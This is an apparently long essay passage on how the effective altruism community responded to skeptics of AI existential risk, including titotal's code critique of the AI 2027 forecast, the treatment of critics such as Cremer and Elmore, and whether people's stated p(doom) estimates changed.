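The most pointed complaint about the reception of Thorstad's work came from mhendric, a reader who had changed his or her mind on a handful of issues because of the blog. In a comment on the December update, the reader wrote that key organizations such as 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy had not visibly taken up Thorstad's papers, which had been "briefly acknowledged, then simply ignored". The comment noted that *Ethics*, which published the paper on moral mathematics, is among the most respected journals in its field, and doubted that the same organizations would have passed over a paper in *Science* or *Nature*. The reader thought the natural response would have been to add background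 risk to the existing models or publish new ones, but had seen no examples and asked people to send some.

Some of this is too harsh. Ord had answered the moral mathematics paper in a Forum discussion, and Rethink Priorities was modeling changing risk, which is more or less what the reader asked for. Bentham's Bulldog published a long reply the following year.

Ord replied only in comments, and Rethink Priorities is not one of the organizations the reader named. The reader's comment about 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy is one person's impression, though nobody in the thread offered a counterexample. Open Philanthropy had sought Thorstad's opinion when it commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report. Thorstad has since said that not all of the academic reviews it commissioned were enthusiastic, and that it didn't always act on them. Staff may have read his papers, thought the time of perils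 likely enough to justify their priorities, and seen no need to write that down, in which case outsiders couldn't tell that they had read them.

### Journals and forums

Thorstad's habits may explain part of the silence. In the discussion of his update, a reader asked him about two of Ord's Forum posts, one on the value of speeding up progress and one on comparing long-term outcomes. Thorstad answered briefly that nobody had yet proposed a way to speed up progress that was good enough for him to comment on. He added that philosophers seldom engage with one another on internet forums, which they regard as a kind of public outreach. His first reaction to posts by Ord and others was to wish they were research papers.

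A longtermist who wants a proper exchange with Thorstad has to get through peer review first, and most people in the movement work faster than that allows. Journal editors and referees weren't eager for the debate either. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems because the editor thought the work it criticized was too weak, and worried that publishing a critique might make that work look more scientific than it was. A referee for his moral mathematics paper wanted a stronger conclusion. Thorstad had written that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk would be far from astronomical, and the referee thought the only assumptions worth considering were those that made it extremely small.

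The two audiences also want different things on the most important point in the dispute, the probability of a time of perils. The standard reply to Thorstad is that even a 1% chance of one makes reducing risk very valuable. To answer it, he would have to say whether his own figure is 1% or a millionth of that. Effective altruists state such numbers all the time. Thorstad leaves them out of his papers because he doesn't think his arguments support any particular number, and he expects that referees would make him remove it. This is a respectable scholarly rule, but it lets his opponents pick the number.

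### titotal takes apart a forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Scott Alexander wrote most of the prose. The forecasters behind it included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had given two of the highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

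titotal had planned to ignore the story and wait for it to be wrong. It kept spreading, though, and in June titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the roughly 300 lines of code behind one part of it. That part estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply.

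The simpler of the two methods in the code starts from METR's measurements of the longest task AI can complete with 80% reliability. This "time horizon" was 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecasters chose a horizon that would count as superhuman (ten years for Lifland, six weeks for a colleague) and projected the trend until it got there. They gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Add up all the doublings and you get

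4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon doubles infinitely many times in less than four years, and so becomes infinite. The date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so even if AI in 2025 could only do tasks that take a human a nanosecond, the curve would reach infinity on the same day. titotal thought such a strange curve needed strong evidence, but found four short arguments, one of which counted against it.

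METR had only 11 data points, too few to show which curve was right. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, the length of task AI could complete was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. Across six curves, each with a plausible argument for which points to trust, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranged from within a year to never.

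### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for errors, and he replied in the comments less than five hours after it went up. Speaking for Kokotajlo as well, he admitted several mistakes and awarded titotal $500 under a bounty program the project had already advertised. He still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and he didn't expect the criticisms to move the project's overall median much. He later edited the comment to say they plausibly would.

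The project's long answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, followed in December 2025. Its authors disagreed with most of the critique but went through it almost line by line. These were some of the main exchanges:

| titotal's objection | The forecasters' answer | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run backward, the model makes AI progress in 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. One forecaster's own guess was 3% to 30%. | This came from a bug. | They fixed it, which delays the median by nine months. |
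| The "exponential" curve also bends upward once AI helps with research. | True, and hard to describe briefly. | They reworded the write-up. |
| They fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but typed their own dates into the simulation. | The curve informed those dates. | They clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from their next model. |
| Companies now release models sooner after training them. The forecasters cited this as a sign of acceleration, but it would make the true trend slower. | They agreed. | They removed the argument. |
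| The graph they showed the public didn't come from the model. | They meant it as a simplified picture and should have labeled it better. | They apologized and revised the graph and its caption. |
| The curve that reaches infinity has little support. | Their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but the idea is right. | They now think it deserves *more* than Lifland's original 45%. |

The bug is a good example of what this kind of criticism can catch. The model assumed that AI was already multiplying the speed of research by 1.1, and that a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. For the halfway point the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers:

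√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the *extra* speed, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Because of a faulty formula, the published model had AI tripling the pace of research at a stage where its designer expected less than a doubling. titotal had noticed that the formula also implied AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier. The forecasters admitted that they hadn't run the model backward before publishing it, and that doing so would have revealed the bug.

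The forecasters fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few they spotted themselves. These fixes moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters replied that such corrections are normal in a young field and that 30% is still a lot. They also added a notice to the website explaining that 2027, the year in the forecast's name, had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

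titotal made a mistake too, accusing the write-up of leaving out a parameter that was in one of its tables, and apologized for it.

### The disagreement that remained

The two sides ended up further apart on the curve itself. The forecasters mainly argue that, because the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have a horizon with no upper limit. For the horizon to get from 15 minutes to no limit with a finite amount of progress, the doublings must eventually speed up. This argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish whether the speedup starts at 15 minutes or at 15 years, and the forecast depends heavily on that. Lifland guessed that the speedup becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take people weeks and tasks that take them months. He estimated that the formula was too aggressive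 for short tasks, but he hadn't found a better one that was equally simple.

They had a better answer to the nanosecond example. They argued that if AI were that weak, it would also be at an earlier and slower part of the curve, so lowering the starting horizon should also mean lengthening the first doubling. This answer makes the curve less absurd, but it isn't evidence that the curve is right.

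They liked titotal's demonstration that many curves fit the data, and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog, but they disagreed about what to do in response. titotal objected to people "basing life decisions" on shoddy models and recommended plans that would work across a very wide range of futures. In the comments on the critique, Ben West asked which less shoddy model people should use instead. Gregory Lewis answered that they could use many, including some in which progress stalls, and give this one very little weight. Lifland basically agreed about robust plans, but thought you can't choose one without at least a vague idea of how likely the various futures are. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, has to make some assumption about timing whichever option they choose.

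Other readers were divided in similar ways. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the EA Forum, called the critique phenomenal but defended using imperfect forecasts. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for detailed and fair work. But he objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title and thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

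### Why titotal got more than a reply

Of these three critics, only titotal got someone to change a number. One likely reason is that the bug made the code contradict the forecasters' own beliefs, which people could see without sharing titotal's view of AI. Thorstad's main claim depends on how likely a time of perils is, which no one can settle by running a program. Karnofsky's 2012 critique similarly drew quick concessions about the Singularity Institute's management and a much longer argument about tools and agents.

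Having somebody responsible for the model also helped. The forecasters had published their code, offered money for corrections and were already working on a new version that could include them. Grace had assembled the argument she criticized from conversations. Nobody in particular was responsible for it, and the people who answered her were volunteers. Thorstad criticized specific calculations by named authors, but people seldom update a finished paper or book.

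titotal wrote to the forecasters beforehand, showed Lifland a draft and published where they would read it. Thorstad posted on the Forum as well, so the choice of venue can't explain everything. AI 2027 was also famous, which gave its authors a strong reason to defend it in public. With only three cases, and all of these advantages on titotal's side, there is no way to tell how much each one mattered.

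How much people conceded depended more on how easily a point could be checked than on how much was at stake. titotal's most serious objection was to the curve, and the forecasters responded by trusting the curve more. Giving it up would only have changed their date for superhuman AI, and they could still have believed that it would probably be catastrophic. Nobody offered a $500 bounty for Thorstad's critique, which had more at stake. A large funder that accepted his arithmetic and had no good argument for a time of perils would have to reconsider where most of its longtermist money goes.

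## Social costs, unequal scrutiny and departures

Some critics complain that effective altruism treats people badly when they doubt the case for AI risk. This is a more serious complaint than that a funder left a critique unanswered, since the funder may just disagree with the critique. The complaint about treatment tends to combine four claims, any of which could be true without the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What can look the same |
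|---|---|---|
| Readers judge skeptical arguments more strictly | The same readers forgive a flaw in an essay that says the risk is high and reject an essay with the same flaw that says it is low | The skeptical essay really is weaker |
| Skeptics lose jobs, grants or friends | Employers or funders treat people worse after they voice doubts than they treat similar colleagues who don't | A contract ends on schedule |
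| Skeptics keep quiet | People give lower probabilities in anonymous surveys than under their own names | People have nothing to add |
| Skeptics drift away because they care less about the subject | They leave at the same rate whether people treated them well or badly | People leave because of bad treatment and are too polite to say so |

Very little of this evidence is public, and what is public is mostly personal accounts, Forum votes and career histories. A personal account is good evidence that somebody felt afraid or hurt, but much weaker evidence of why a grant was denied, because applicants seldom see how funders decide. The claims can also reinforce one another, because people who believe that doubters lose grants will keep quiet even if the belief is false.

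### The reaction to "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticizing the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. They thought this approach dominated the field and built contested moral values into its analysis. In a Forum post, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described how people had reacted to drafts of the paper (Cremer and Kemp, 2021).

The paper is about the study of existential risk in general and doesn't argue that AI is safe. One reader noted that it treats stopping AGI development as an option. The episode therefore shows how people responded to a challenge to the movement's leading thinkers, and they might respond differently to someone with a low p(doom).

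Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th. Many of the effective altruists who read it improved it with careful counterarguments. Others accused the pair of poor scholarship or bad intentions, and some tried to stop them from publishing, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars said in private that criticizing central figures could cut off money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer didn't know whether they were right. Other members thanked the pair for "standing in the firing line" but asked not to be named.

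Several grantmakers replied in the comments. MacAskill apologized for what the authors had been through, offered to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism, and promised to consider suggestions by the end of January. The head of EA Funds also wanted to pay for critiques. Another grantmaker wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any of their funding decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

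These replies suggest that the funders did not want to punish critics, or at least did not want to appear to. But the warnings had come from colleagues, whose warnings can frighten an author even when no funder has made a threat. Cremer's account is good evidence that people censored themselves and that the authors suffered personally, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a grant.

Cremer wrote that reviewers had demanded a great deal of evidence for the value of democracy, while the field had adopted "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. Comparing the evidence demanded for different ideas is a good way to look for unequal scrutiny, but the people who reviewed her drafts may not have been the people who had adopted that idea. She and Kemp had also picked about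 half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Cremer found that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That could reflect loyalty, or people who identify with the movement may sincerely disagree with more of the paper.

A commenter called Rubi wrote that the paper was poorly argued, covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, such as the difficulty of giving future generations a vote. Rubi also asked what "tried to prevent this paper from being published" meant in practice, and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. "Speaking abstractly", Rubi added, funders may stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, and that nobody asked other work in the field to address every possible counterargument. She took the remark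 about funders as a hint about her own funding. Rubi denied this and said the paper was well within acceptable limits.

The funder and the critic could both be sincere. A funder has to judge quality, and a critic can't tell from outside whether "low quality" means a bad argument or an unwelcome conclusion. One participant suggested having more funders who don't defer to one another, so that repeated rejection would be better evidence of weak work.

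Another participant stayed anonymous, explaining that open disagreement would "probably destroy any prospects" of a job or grant in the movement. A moderator warned this person for being rude to other users, and noted that people on the popular side of other arguments had also been warned. Anyone who already expected punishment for dissent could have read the warning as an example of it.

### Why doubters write less

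In 2024, titotal suggested that a "motivation gap" could explain the poor quality of much criticism, even if no one mistreated critics. Like Sempere and his colleagues, titotal noted that doubters usually move on to other work, while believers have a reason to keep arguing.

titotal illustrated it with an imaginary student, Emily, who sees an advertisement for careers in AI safety and tries to hear the other side. She finds no advertisements for the view that the risk is small. The critics she does find are angry, careless or mainly interested in politics, and the people at her local effective altruism group have a good answer to each of them. She concludes that the risk is high. titotal thought she had made a mistake, because she would have found much the same thing whether or not the risk was high.

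Resources were unequal. titotal put funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars, with hundreds of people working on it full-time, and could think of almost no organizations devoted to arguing the skeptical case. titotal had then earned nothing from skeptical articles. People who write such articles anyway usually need another motive, such as dislike of the movement, political opposition or the fun of debunking, and several of these motives make the writing worse.

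A motivation gap doesn't show which side is right. titotal pointed out that people who worried about the ozone layer were more motivated than people who didn't, and the worried people were correct. The gap can also close when a cause threatens someone's income, as when fossil fuel companies paid for climate denial.

One reader doubted the explanation, writing that the early advocates of AI risk had often lost money and status by taking it up, and that good work on either side comes from people who care about the truth. Another answered that such people still need enough motivation to spend months on a question. Both points seem right, and the second matters more now that believers can get paid for the work.

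titotal wanted readers to promote a skeptical article over an equally good one from the other side because it is rarer, and admitted that this would be "somewhat unfair". As a way to choose what to read, it makes sense. It would be a bad way to choose what to believe, since rarity doesn't make an argument stronger.

titotal also complained about what the movement pays attention to. A hostile magazine article had recently drawn many replies, including some from well-known effective altruists. At about the same time, Thorstad's polite, peer-reviewed paper on the singularity got modest votes and a few comments. Nor could titotal find a clear example of an AI skeptic among the posts the Forum had chosen to promote in the previous year. If that's typical, the problem for careful skeptics is that few people judge their work at all, strictly or otherwise.

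### Skeptics' accounts from 2025 and 2026

Yarrow Bouchard, who helped run a university effective altruism group for several years, wrote in 2025 that her heart was no longer in the movement. The first reason she gave was that its interest in AGI had got completely out of hand. She also objected to its jargon, to the influence of the rationalist site LessWrong, and to how members responded to reports of sexual harassment and racism. She missed the community of about 2015, which focused mainly on global poverty. She didn't report losing a job or a grant.

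In a June post, *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0*, Bouchard (2026) proposed separate names for the older effective altruism movement and the one focused on AI. She added that the EA Forum suppresses criticism of the newer movement, "including through moderation". Readers voted the post below zero. However, she also said in it that Leverage Research, a group that organized some of the early effective altruism conferences, was a cult that had taken over the movement. One reader called this slander without better evidence, and another said that a comment Bouchard had cited didn't support the claim. Bouchard replied that she had grown numb to objections about procedure, which always seemed to be another way of disagreeing with her.

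Bouchard published 20 posts on the Forum between October 2025 and October 2026, most of them skeptical about AI or longtermism, and only the one about the cult has a negative score. Half scored 15 or more, and the highest, which argued that self-driving cars are far from a solved problem, reached 56. Another, on how the movement should react if an AI bubble bursts, drew 76 comments. If voters punished skepticism as such, more of these scores should be negative. Her posts might still do worse than equally good posts arguing the other side, but nobody has made that comparison.

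JWS, who had given out the joke awards, left the Forum in 2025 for several reasons. JWS had seen criticism go unanswered, rejected the idea that morality is about maximizing good outcomes, had few friends in the movement and wanted to spend less time online. JWS was working on AI safety more than before, so boredom with the subject doesn't explain the departure. JWS also kept a pledge to give away a tenth of their income.

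After two periods working at the Centre for Effective Altruism, hbesceli (2026) argued in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* that people can also end up outside the movement without anyone meaning to push them out. When people share the movement's principles but not its usual conclusions, such as the importance of AI safety, others see them as less "aligned" and as weaker candidates for jobs. They feel less at home, have less reason to take part and drift away.

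hbesceli had helped create one of these pressures. From 2018 to 2021, hbesceli managed the centre's grants to local groups and judged them mainly by whether members had gone on to jobs that might have a high impact. Organizers who gave career advice therefore had a reason to steer people toward jobs the centre would recognize. Under such a system, losing an opportunity and losing interest can be stages of the same departure, and an exit survey might record only the loss of interest.

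### Skeptics who did well, and complaints from the other side

Criticism is sometimes popular. hbesceli's post scored 312, more than titotal's critique of AI 2027. Some people who doubted the standard argument also held senior jobs. Garfinkel went on to lead the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in effective altruism. Jaime Sevilla, who runs the forecasting organization Epoch AI, wrote in 2025 that he had become more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more. Open Philanthropy provided much of Epoch's funding.

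Some of the strongest complaints about mistreatment come from people who think the movement isn't worried enough about AI. Holly Elmore organized effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities before leading PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore (2025) wrote that this work had forced her to quit her job and eventually give up a community that was like an extended family. She said moderators had reprimanded her the same week the Forum promoted one of her posts. She also accused Open Philanthropy of lying about why it wouldn't explore a pause and of serving Anthropic's interests, but she offered no evidence of its motives.

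One reader checked Elmore's claims against the votes and found that her posts on AI had mostly scored well over about two years, and that PauseAI had ranked highly in a vote on where to donate. Even a post accusing readers of selling out had a score of 3 from 60 votes, so many people must have upvoted it. Elmore answered that the hostility came from a core of people in the Bay Area who work directly on AI, not from Forum voters. Her answer is also a reason for caution about skeptics' scores, because the people who vote on a post may have no say over anyone's job or grant.

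In a farewell post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore told readers they should all be ashamed of their part in building dangerous technology. One reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier posts, objected to being dismissed. Another cited a survey in which 39% of Forum users wanted people either never to build AGI or to pause now, while 5% wanted to speed it up. A third suspected that members avoided criticizing friends at AI companies because they feared social consequences, the same self-censorship that skeptics describe about the opposite opinion.

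Greg Colbourn, who had put the chance of doom at about 90% if AGI arrived, has also left effective altruism. In a comment on *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0*, he quoted his online profile, which says he left over the movement's "anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance".

These cases make it less likely that people run into trouble because their risk estimates are low. The movement may favor a middle position and make life harder for people on either side of it, or people may reply sharply to any harsh critic, whatever the critic's views. But Elmore and Colbourn mainly objected to the movement's strategy and its ties to AI companies, so their treatment is only indirect evidence of how the movement treats people because of their estimates.

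### The Mechanize dispute

The angriest reaction to any of these skeptics came in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a company intended to help automate the whole economy. Besiroglu was one of seven founders of Epoch, which had introduced itself on the EA Forum in 2022 as an organization that would study trends in machine learning. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to leave in about a month. It also quoted Elmore's reply to Besiroglu, "You are a traitor".

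Many Forum users objected that people who had worked at an organization funded to make AI safer would now speed AI up. But people had known the founders' opinions for some time. Barnett had published his doubts for years, and *aog's Shortform* described the group around Epoch as a distinct circle that expected slow progress followed by explosive growth, was optimistic about alignment and worried about too much regulation. So the anger was mainly about what the three planned to do.

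One commenter argued that the community should welcome criticism of its assumptions about risk but still condemn people who act on such criticism in harmful ways. This distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to apply fairly, because somebody who thinks the danger from AI is small and the benefits are large has good reason to want faster progress. Accepting that belief only as long as nobody acts on it discourages people from holding it.

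Some of the proposed remedies would have affected skeptics who never started a company. Participants debated whether organizations should hire people who share their values. One commenter noted that Epoch had raised money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, and asked whether an organization should return unspent grants if its views change. Donors have a fair interest in that question, but such a rule would give researchers a financial reason not to change their minds.

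Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, also became a target. He wrote that he "selfishly" wanted his friends and family to benefit from AI, and that for older relatives it could matter a lot whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. He said he wouldn't personally accept a century's delay to cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%. A reader cited this to suggest that he supported Mechanize for selfish reasons, but later disowned their own comment.

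Another reader thought nobody would have minded Sevilla loving his family if he had been worried about AI. That is a charge of unequal scrutiny, and many people who work on AI safety do say they do it for their children. One critic answered that protecting your children from a catastrophe also protects everyone else's, while hurrying AI to help your parents may put other people's children at risk. The difference is real, but it depends on believing that faster AI is dangerous, which they disagreed about.

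One person also accused the founders of having basically used Open Philanthropy's grants to develop their startup. When asked for a source, this person admitted that it would be too strong to say the founders had definitely built the company while at Epoch. The founders did get a hearing on the Forum, where a user who liked the November 2025 essay in which Barnett and colleagues answered their critics reposted it with Bouchard's encouragement.

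### Where the critics went

| Critic | Later path | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | Stayed, and led the Centre for the Governance of AI | In 2018 he had rated AI safety and governance far above most other areas |
| Katja Grace | Stayed, and was making the case for AI risk herself by 2026 | She had become more worried than when she joined in 2009 |
| David Thorstad | Moved from Oxford to Vanderbilt University and went on criticizing longtermism | His Oxford job was a postdoctoral post, which is normally temporary |
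| Nuño Sempere | Left the Forum or the movement, according to JWS | JWS gave none |
| Nora Belrose | Worked at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, when she published her critiques | She had no job in the movement to leave |
| Carla Zoe Cremer | Took her criticism of the movement's leadership to a wider public after the collapse of FTX | She wanted changes to how the movement is funded and run |
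| Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil | Left Epoch and started Mechanize | They wanted the benefits of automation as soon as possible |

None of these cases shows the movement expelling someone for a low estimate of AI risk. Thorstad's comes closest to the usual picture of a critic who leaves, but he kept working with longtermists. He edited a 2025 anthology, *Essays on Longtermism*, with Jacob Barrett and Hilary Greaves, who had directed the institute where he worked in Oxford. Sempere's website still hosts a copy of the Forum, including hbesceli's post, so even he hasn't cut every tie. Cremer reported the most serious personal consequences, and she was criticizing how the whole field works.

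The table can't show how often skeptics leave, because it contains only people whose criticism became well known. These critics can usually find work and an audience elsewhere, but a student who raises the same doubts at a local group may not be able to. The table also omits people who left without explaining why.

Leaving is also common among people who aren't skeptics. hbesceli knew no long-standing effective altruists who still belonged to a local group, and only a handful who were active on the Forum. Finding out whether skepticism makes people more likely to leave would require following a group of newcomers for several years, including those who stop replying. Until then, outsiders can't distinguish a member who lost interest in AI from one whose colleagues warned them to keep quiet, because both have stopped posting.

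## Whether stated probabilities moved

A critic who leaves effective altruism may still have changed the beliefs of people who stayed. Showing that a critique lowered someone's estimate of AI risk requires two estimates from that person, made on different dates in answer to the same question, and a statement from them that the critique was the reason. Few people have left such a complete record.

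How far an estimate should move depends on how surprising the critique is. Suppose you give AI catastrophe a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then read a critique that is three times likelier to look this strong if AI isn't going to cause a catastrophe than if it is. Your odds should fall to a third of what they were:

1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27

Odds of 1 to 27 are a probability of about 3.6%. A reader who starts at 10% should stay there if they think clever people could write an equally good critique whether or not there will be a catastrophe. If the critique is only 1.2 times likelier to look this strong when there will be no catastrophe, the reader should move to about 8.5%, and would probably still say "about 10%".

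### How AI progress can hide an effect

AI improved very quickly during the years when most of these critiques appeared. Suppose the critique has lowered your estimate from 10% to 3.6%, and then a company releases a model whose abilities are four times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Your odds rise to 4 to 27, or about 13%. Without the critique, you would be at 31%, but anyone who compares only your old and new figures will see a rise from 10% to 13% and may conclude that the critique did nothing.

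Asking people for their reasons helps, though they may not be able to separate one influence from another. It also helps to ask how likely a catastrophe is *if* people build very advanced AI by some date, because someone who only comes to expect such AI sooner has less reason to change their answer to that question.

Estimates can also rise when AI progress surprises nobody. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be

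0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

When GPT-6 comes out, their probability will probably rise to 50%. That is rational, because there was also a smaller chance of a much larger drop, to 10%. It would be a mistake to say 10% today because GPT-6 feels unreal, and then jump to 50% when it arrives on schedule.

If someone's beliefs are consistent, the chance that their estimate will ever grow by a factor of x is at most 1 in x. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% therefore implies at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever raise it above 0.2%. (By 2023, according to Carlsmith, Thorstad considered even 0.00002% "too generous" and doubted that estimating AI risk made good methodological sense.) The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, so he should be at least 99% sure that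 his estimate will never drop to 99%.

A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated that someone with consistent beliefs should give less than a 0.5% chance to swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Real people's estimates move more than this, and Christiano had admitted that his own answers changed a lot from day to day. People whose estimates vary this much are partly reporting their mood, so a small change between two of them is very weak evidence that anything persuaded them.

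### Carlsmith's revision

The best-documented change is in Carlsmith's own estimate. In May 2022 he wrote in a note added to his report that it was now above 10%, up from about 5% a year earlier.

He explained the change a year later. He had given a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070, so his 5% implied that when he met such systems he would be about 92% sure things would turn out fine. When he imagined facing a machine better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He admitted that fear can mislead. Someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. But he thought he would have much more data about AI by then, so he gave his expected reaction some weight.

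Most skeptics would not accept imagined fear as evidence. Sempere, for example, distrusted how people's surroundings can make them receptive to an idea. Carlsmith's arithmetic is harder to dismiss, because anyone who gives a low overall probability of catastrophe and a high probability of advanced AI has to be comfortable with being optimistic about how advanced AI would turn out.

Shorter timelines probably don't explain the whole revision, since certainty about timelines alone would have raised his 5% only to about 8%. If he started from 7%, to include disasters outside his six premises, it would have raised his estimate to almost 11%, so timelines could explain the whole revision only on the most generous reading. The change also came six months before ChatGPT's release. But "above 10%" is only just outside the range over which his estimate had already varied with his mood in 2021.

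Carlsmith revised his estimate upward, away from the reviewers who had put the risk far lower. Soares had told him that 5% was much too low, and when the draft came out another reader objected that it implied being about 95% confident of avoiding disaster. Carlsmith later gave a similar reason for the change, but that doesn't show that either Soares or the other reader persuaded him.

Katja Grace's part is more surprising. Carlsmith thanks her for "extensive discussion and inspiration" and relies on one of her comparisons. Calling AI risk abstract, she had said, is like calling World War II abstract in 1935 because it hasn't happened yet. So the author of the best-known list of holes in the case for AI risk helped Carlsmith explain why he should worry more. (He also thanks Aschenbrenner, whose estimate was 0.5%, for comments.)

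The closest thing to a success for the skeptics was Carlsmith's small move toward the superforecasters' 1% in October 2023. He explained in a footnote to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he had become a little more skeptical of his own reasoning. He cited the superforecasters in that project and the persuasion tournament, as well as financial markets and academic economists, who mostly weren't expecting AI to cause explosive growth. He reasoned that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more so.

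How much less depends on what he expected them to say. Suppose he was at 10%, thought it 80% likely that they would come out lower than him, and would have gone up to 14% if they hadn't. (These numbers are invented.) His possible later estimates have to average 10%, so the lower result should take him only to 9%:

0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%

Carlsmith hadn't made a forecast in advance, but he thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely, which makes a small change reasonable. He gave the reason for the change and its direction, but no new probability. He was also moved mainly by the fact that good forecasters disagreed with him, rather than by their arguments. One participant in the persuasion tournament thought even this gave the forecasters too much credit, and commented that most of the superforecasters there had not engaged with the arguments in any depth.

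### Other before-and-after figures

Aird, who posts on the forum as MichaelA, collected dozens of early estimates in a public database and recorded what each person was estimating (Aird 2020). Later figures are often estimates of something different, which readers can check by comparing them with his entries.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Reason given, or problem with the comparison |
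|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | 5%, catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 (2021) | Over 10%, same question (2022) | He expected to be more afraid of such systems than 5% implied |
| Rohin Shah | About 5%, catastrophe from AI working against humans (2020) | About 9%, same question (2020) | He became more pessimistic about sudden jumps in ability |
| An EA Forum writer | 3.38%, p(doom) | 17.42%, p(doom), a year later | The writer stopped discounting their own argument so heavily |
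| Toby Ord | 10%, catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years (2020) | No new figure (2024) | He said the old figures were heavily rounded and hadn't changed much |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.1% to 1%, AI catastrophe this century (2020) | 0.4%, Carlsmith's six premises by 2070 (2021) | The later question is narrower |
| Will MacAskill | 1%, existential risk of every kind this century (2019–2020) | About 3%, takeover by misaligned AI | The questions differ |
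| Paul Christiano | 10%, share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI (2019) | 22%, any AI takeover (2023) | The questions differ |

Shah, an AI safety researcher, changed his figure within a year and gave a clear reason, but it involved a jump in ability, the assumption Garfinkel had attacked. Shah therefore moved in the opposite direction from the one Garfinkel's argument suggests. He later answered a narrower question by putting his own numbers into Carlsmith's six premises. He got 3%, then about 4% after deciding that he had underestimated one premise, as he wrote in the Alignment Newsletter. This figure covered only one line of argument and had a deadline of 2070, so comparing it with his earlier 9% does not show that his concern had halved.

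In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, the Forum writer describes assigning probabilities to 11 reasons for not expecting doom, such as that AI won't try to conquer the universe or that alignment is solvable. Together they implied a 37.5% chance of doom. The writer thought this was far too high and adjusted for possible biases and for things the model left out, which lowered the estimate to 3.38% and divided the odds by about 17. Sempere had recommended this kind of discount for long arguments with loose concepts. A year later, the writer had largely abandoned it. Some of the 11 probabilities had also changed, but the much smaller adjustment accounted for most of the increase to 17.42%.

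Ord told readers in *The Precipice Revisited* that people ask him how the risks have changed more often than they ask him anything else. His figure is a poor instrument for answering them. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* noticed that a margin of a factor of 3 is about what you get by rounding to the nearest power of ten. If Ord rounded that way, anything between about 3% and 32% would come out as 1 in 10, and a critique could halve his real estimate without changing the published one. (His table also contains entries such as 1 in 30, so he may have rounded less coarsely than that.)

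In 2020, James Fodor responded to *The Precipice* by estimating the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Fodor's figure covered only one route to catastrophe, and he asked readers not to take it very seriously. Shah disputed some of the inputs and, according to Aird, arrived at a substantially higher estimate.

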